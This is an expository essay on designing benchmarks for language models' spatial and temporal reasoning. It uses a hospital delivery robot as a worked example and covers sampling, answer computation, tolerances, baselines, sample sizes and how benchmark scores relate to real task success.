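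A probe can find information that the model never uses, so An and colleagues also changed Qwen's internal activity to see whether its answers changed. When they replaced the activity in the middle layers with activity from a different set of moves, the answers shifted towards the position those moves would give. The shift was largest in layers 14 to 18 and very small in the final layers. Turning off the features most closely linked to position reduced accuracy on the same task by 14.5 per cent, while turning off unrelated features made almost no difference. For this task at least, Qwen used some information about position to reach its answers.

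An and colleagues report that turning off features linked to direction reduced accuracy on the heading task by 29 per cent. This result is harder to accept because Qwen was already close to the guess rate on the task, and the probe detected no trace of the heading.

The three tasks relied on mostly different features, with an overlap of only 12 to 18 per cent. An and colleagues conclude that these models have fragments of spatial representation rather than a single map that serves every task. This would explain why success on one kind of spatial question often fails to carry over to another. The probes also worked much less well in the final layers, which they take as a sign that the models only weakly use spatial information when they answer. A simpler explanation may be that the model has already used the position by then, since the last layers only have to produce the letter of an answer.

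## Building a benchmark that reflects real spatio-temporal tasks

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from a lift to a ward, along a corridor 40 metres long and 2.4 metres wide. A tracking system logs the positions of tagged trolleys and beds every second. Nurses ask the robot questions such as "Where was the meal trolley at 14:05?" At 14:06, the robot also has to predict whether the corridor will be clear at 14:10 to choose a route. The hospital wants a benchmark to help it choose a language model for the robot. Anyone who builds a benchmark for a real task faces the same decisions.

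### Naming the task and the claim

The builder should first write down what a good score is supposed to show. The hospital's claim could be that, from the tracking log, the model can locate a trolley to within 3 metres at any time in the past hour and can forecast four minutes ahead whether the robot can cross the corridor without stopping.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) assumes that evidence supports a particular claim, and that stronger claims need more evidence. The hospital's claim needs evidence from one building, while a claim that the model "reasons about space and time" would need evidence from many places and many kinds of question. A claim is too vague if nobody can name a result that would count against it.

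The claim covers two abilities, so the benchmark needs two scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term content validity for whether a test covers a whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure. An average over 1,000 questions about past positions and 70 forecasts would reveal almost nothing about forecasting. Bean and colleagues also recommend stating what a test leaves out. This benchmark leaves out people on foot, for example, who have no tags.

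### Sampling situations

The builder can draw moments from the log at random or choose them by type. If the robot would find the corridor blocked 8 per cent of the time, a random sample of 1,070 forecasts would include only about 86 blocked cases, and the margin of error for those cases would be up to 11 points. A program that always answered "clear" would score 92 per cent.

Drawing 535 clear and 535 blocked cases cuts the largest margin of error for each to about 4 points. The builder can then reweight the results to match real frequencies. If 92 per cent of real cases are clear and 8 per cent are blocked, a model that is right on 90 per cent of clear cases and 80 per cent of blocked ones would be right on 0.92 × 90 + 0.08 × 80 = about 89 per cent overall.

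Using whatever data is at hand is easier but can skew the test. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3 per cent of benchmarks took their items only from readily available datasets. Their example is mathematics exams that ban calculators, which use numbers suited to easy arithmetic and so are a poor test of harder sums. If the hospital sampled only quiet afternoons, the mistake would show when accuracy fell during the morning rush.

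### Recorded logs, maps or simulators

| Source | In favour | Against | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs | real movement and real gaps | wrong labels, privacy, few rare events | the log disagrees with video of the same scene |
| Maps | cheap, and software can check the answers | nothing moves, and maps go out of date | answers change when someone updates the map |
| Simulators | exact positions, any event on demand | objects move only as the designers decided | models rank differently on a small recorded set |

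Simulated data also needs checking. Ni and colleagues inspected all 1,200 of their simulated samples by hand and discarded 136.

A simulator can also use the same scene for both questions and robot tasks. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated homes in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*. They tested models on 3,256 questions and robots on 14 tasks that involve handling objects and 10 that involve moving through a building. They had no results from physical robots.

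The hospital should build its main test from recorded logs, because its claim is about real corridors. It can use a simulator for rare events, such as two beds meeting beside a trolley, and report those results separately.

### Computing the answers

A program can compute the answers from coordinates and timestamps. In the full log, the trolley is 14.6 metres from the lift at 14:05:00. If the robot's clock runs 3 seconds behind the tracking system's and the trolley moves at 0.8 metres per second, the answer will be 2.4 metres off. This kind of error produces wrong answers for moving objects but not parked ones.

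The forecast requires a definition of "clear". The trolley has stood against the wall, 24 metres from the lift, since shortly after 14:05. It is 0.7 metres wide, a bed is 1 metre wide, and the robot needs a gap of 0.8 metres. The robot can pass the trolley or a bed alone, but a bed beside the trolley leaves a gap of only 0.7 metres.

At 14:10:00, a bed is beside part of the trolley, 25 metres from the lift, and moving towards the lift at 0.5 metres per second, so the corridor is blocked. But a robot that leaves the lift at that moment, travelling at 0.8 metres per second, meets the bed about 15 metres along, where there is room to pass. It reaches the trolley after 30 seconds, well after the bed has moved past it. The robot is choosing a route, so "clear" should mean that it can cross without stopping, and the answer is yes.

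The ward had booked the bed for 14:10, but the porter left 30 seconds early. If the porter had left on time, the bed and the robot would have met beside the trolley, and the answer would be no.

A second program, written from the definitions without using the first program's code, should produce the same answers. For standard relations, such as whether a path crosses an area, the benchmark's builder can use existing geometry software, as Quan and colleagues did.

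### Turning a perception log into questions

In *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams*, Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) generate questions from perception logs, which list the objects that a camera or other sensor detected at each moment. Their system, FESTS, searches for sequences of video frames using an extended form of regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text.

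For example, the pattern [car][car] finds two consecutive frames that each contain a car. The cars may be different, so Anderson and colleagues added a way to require that the object be the same in each frame. They also added patterns about all objects of a kind, such as "every pedestrian is at least 1 metre from the truck".

To make an item, a person writes a question in English and the corresponding formal pattern. The program takes a stretch of up to 16 frames from the log, finds every frame that fits the pattern, and generates an explanation. It then saves the question, frames, matching frames and explanation together.

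In the hospital, a question could be: "When were the same trolley and the same bed side by side for at least two consecutive readings?" The trolley is 1 metre long and the bed 2 metres, so they are side by side when their centres are less than 1.5 metres apart along the corridor. With one reading every two seconds, the log gives:

| Time | Trolley, metres from lift | Bed, metres from lift | Distance apart | Match |
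|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:09:56 | 24 | 27 | 3 | no |
| 14:09:58 | 24 | 26 | 2 | no |
| 14:10:00 | 24 | 25 | 1 | yes |
| 14:10:02 | 24 | 24 | 0 | yes |
| 14:10:04 | 24 | 23 | 1 | yes |
| 14:10:06 | 24 | 22 | 2 | no |

The correct answer is 14:10:00 to 14:10:04, and anyone can check it against the table.

Anderson and colleagues applied 15 question templates to 180 driving scenes, each recorded by seven cameras, to produce over 27,000 examples. Errors in the log's labels can make the answers wrong. People also write each English question and its pattern by hand, so the two can disagree, as StepGame's sentences and labels did. One bad template could spoil about 1,800 examples. Questions about overlapping boxes also need care, because a car can overlap a bus in the image while being far behind it.

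Training on these examples raised a small Qwen model's score for finding the right frames from 48.5 to 87.5 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 84.8 per cent. The training and test questions appear to come from the same 15 templates, which would favour the trained model. A fairer test would use templates that the model never trained on.

### Faults in a set of robot-navigation questions

*ReMEmbR* (Anwar, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) presents a memory system for robots and NaVQA, a set of 210 questions about what a wheeled robot saw on a university campus. Five robotics experts wrote the questions from seven recordings, each 15 to 30 minutes long. About a third ask for a position, and another third are yes/no questions.

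Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone (2025), in *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment*, found several faults when they tested their own memory system, DAAAM:

- The yes/no answers are mostly "yes", so a cautious model that often answers "no" can score below 50 per cent.
- The prompts for several systems contained worked examples that are also in the test.
- For questions about where an object is, the answer key gives the place from which the robot saw it. This favours systems that store the robot's position with each image.
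- For 22 of the 210 questions, the recorded answer time falls outside the stretch of video that the question covers.
- Some labels are wrong or imprecise, which matters more in such a small set.

Removing the worked examples lowered one version of the ReMEmbR system's score on descriptive questions from 58 to 48 per cent, but raised another's from 58 to 61 per cent.

Gorlo and colleagues relabelled the positions and tested the systems on whole recordings. DAAAM scored 71 per cent on descriptive questions, compared with 46 per cent for the better ReMEmbR version. The corrections are sensible, but the same team built DAAAM, so an independent relabelling would be stronger evidence.

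The hospital could make the same mistakes in its benchmark. For example, if a nurse reports seeing the trolley from the lift, the answer key must give the trolley's position, not the nurse's.

### Writing the descriptions

Templates make descriptions easy to produce and check, while people supply wording that a programmer wouldn't think of. Language models can reword templated descriptions with little effort, but they may change the meaning. To catch this, someone who hasn't seen the log can extract the facts from the new text, and those facts can then be compared with the log.

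The choice depends on what the model will read in use. The hospital's model will read the tracking log itself, so nobody needs to turn the log into prose. Only the nurses' questions need natural wording, such as "Where had the lunch trolley got to by five past two?" At the pace of SpartQA's volunteers, collecting 1,070 of these would take about 100 hours. The robot's software requests the forecasts, so one fixed wording is enough for them. If nurses who see the log still can't tell what a question means, the problem is the wording.

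### Tolerances and more than one right answer

NaVQA accepts positions within 15 metres of the correct answer and times within 2 minutes of it, which is too generous for short distances and times. Many of its clips are under 2 minutes long, so any moment in them counts as correct. In the hospital corridor, always answering "20 metres from the lift" would be correct for three quarters of the possible positions.

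The error tolerance should come from the task. If the robot's camera can recognise a trolley 3 metres away, 3 metres is a reasonable tolerance, and the fixed answer would be right only 15 per cent of the time. The builder should also report the typical error in metres, because errors of 4 metres and 40 metres would both simply count as wrong.

Every NaVQA question has a single answer, but Anwar and colleagues point out that real questions often have several. If the hospital has two meal trolleys, the benchmark can accept either position or expect the model to ask which one the nurse means. When the log leaves several positions possible, a program like RoomSpace's consistency checker can accept any answer that fits the log. Chen and colleagues instead removed questions whose objects were too close to the dividing line between two answers. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes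 hard cases that a real robot will meet.

For forecasts, the model should give a probability. A forecast of "blocked" would have been reasonable at 14:06, because the booked bed would have met the robot beside the trolley. It would have been wrong only because the porter left early. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability that the corridor will be clear and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the corridor was clear and 0 if it was blocked. Lower scores are better. A 30 per cent forecast of "clear" would score 0.7² = 0.49 here. The builder should reweight the blocked and clear cases to their real frequencies before averaging.

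### Adding noise and gaps

The builder can use the gaps already in the real log or remove readings with a program. Removing readings lets the builder test the same situation with more or less information. But if the hospital's tags usually fail near the metal lift, removing readings at random would make the test too easy.

Suppose the model sees no readings between 14:04:50, when the trolley was 6 metres from the lift, and 14:05:10, when it was 22 metres away. If the trolley can't move faster than 1.2 metres per second, it was between 10 and 18 metres away at 14:05:00. With a gap of a minute, it could have been almost anywhere in the corridor, and the correct answer would be that its position can't be determined from the log. If no method beats a fixed guess, the test leaves out too much information.

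### Setting baselines

| Baseline | Position at 14:05 | Corridor at 14:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | always "20 metres": right for 15% of positions | always "92% likely to be clear": Brier score 0.074 |
| Hidden input | the question without the log | the question without the log or bookings |
| Classical algorithm | a straight line between the two nearest readings: 14.0 metres, an error of 0.6 | assume that nothing moves after 14:06: "clear" |
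| People | porters with the same log, paper and enough time | the same |

A language model that can't beat a straight-line forecast should not calculate positions, but it could still help by interpreting the nurse's question and passing it to a program. The simple forecast of "clear" was right this time only because the bed left early, so the builder needs many cases to judge it. Only 32.4 per cent of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline.

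Testing an untrained model without the input can miss patterns that a model could learn from the test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a stricter check. They split the test into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and test it on the fifth without the images. They repeat this until they have tested on every part.

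On VSI-Bench, a set of template questions about videos of rooms, this training raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points, partly because more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". The check took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor. In the hospital, the trained model might learn that meal trolleys are usually near the ward at lunchtime. The builder should keep each day's questions in the same part so that the model can't learn the answers from neighbouring questions.

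### Deciding whether models may write code

Models should be allowed to write code if the finished system will be able to run it. The hospital's robot has a computer, so forbidding code would mostly test arithmetic that the model doesn't need to do itself. Testing with and without code shows where a failure comes from, since code helped STARK's models locate objects but often made tracking worse.

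The program must not have access to the full log, or it could look up the 14.6 metres. It should also be final before the test starts. Chen and colleagues let models improve their robot-control programs over 10 practice runs per task, then froze the programs for the test.

### How many items to make and which to keep back

The hospital needs about 1,070 items for each score, or 2,140 in total, for a margin of error of 3 points at 95 per cent confidence. Like bAbI questions that share a story, ten questions about the same hour of the log are not independent. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research. The correction divides the number of items by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of questions per recording and ρ is how strongly the results within a recording are correlated. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.1, 1,070 questions are equivalent to about 560 independent ones, and the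 margin grows to 4 points. Asking one question about each of 1,070 different hours avoids this correlation but requires about 90 days of daytime logs.

Comparing two models needs a separate sample-size calculation, which usually aims for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 70 per cent accuracy from 75 per cent takes about 1,250 independent items per model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models item by item on the same questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15 per cent of the items, about 460 items are enough.

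Some items should stay private, because published ones can end up in training data. Defense One (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST does this in a testing programme that gives developers data not meant for training. The hospital should withhold whole days and at least one other corridor, because questions about the same hour are too similar to serve as fresh items.

A benchmark also needs new questions about familiar scenes. Chen and colleagues' basic robot controller moved towards the correct object in 41.6 per cent of runs with new layouts, but in only 16.1 per cent of runs with a training layout and a request for a different object. In 70 per cent of the latter runs, it moved towards a wrong object. The hospital can test for this problem by asking about the medicine trolley in a log that the model has seen only with questions about the meal trolley.

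### Comparing scores with success at the task

Even a well-made question set may not predict how a robot will perform. *VLM4VLA* (2026) built robot controllers from different models and compared their success with the models' scores on questions about images. The scores closely matched robot success on one robot benchmark, Calvin, but had no apparent link to it on two others. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.15) between question scores and robot success across eight models.

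Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.56 to 0.71 between question accuracy and robot success, but these compare 14 tasks, not different models. They suggest which tasks will be hard, not which model to buy. The link was weak for the ten navigation tasks, which are closer to the hospital's. Three recent models took both the question test and a test in which they wrote programs to control the robot:

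| Model | Questions about a single image | Tasks completed by its programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 82.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.5% | 51.4% |

The model with the lowest question score completed the most tasks, though its lead over GPT-6 is small. All the programs could call the same perception tools, which may have made each model's own visual ability matter less.

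The hospital should therefore run real deliveries. Ten models making 200 deliveries each, at 3 minutes per delivery, would take 100 hours of robot time. Even with ten models, a correlation of 0.7 between benchmark scores and delivery results would have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Replaying recorded days takes less robot time and allows more models, but it can't show how porters react to the robot.

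A benchmark should use logged arrival times, rather than an AI model's judgment, to decide whether a delivery succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 systems that use AI models to judge robots' attempts at tasks. The best system scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and the systems tended to label unclear cases as successes.

The models also need a test unrelated to space or time. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks on different subjects often agreed as closely as those on the same subject. If a general knowledge test predicts deliveries as well as the corridor questions do, the hospital doesn't need its own benchmark to choose a model.

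### What to report

The hospital should publish its claim, how it chose the situations, its definition of "clear", the tolerances and the baselines. Each score needs a margin of error, yet only 16 per cent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the result on every item, so that others can check what a benchmark measures. For the private items, the hospital can release each model's right and wrong answers without the questions. Outsiders could then recalculate the margins and compare models item by item, but they would have to trust the answer key. Publishing a sample of retired items, with their log entries, would let them check it.
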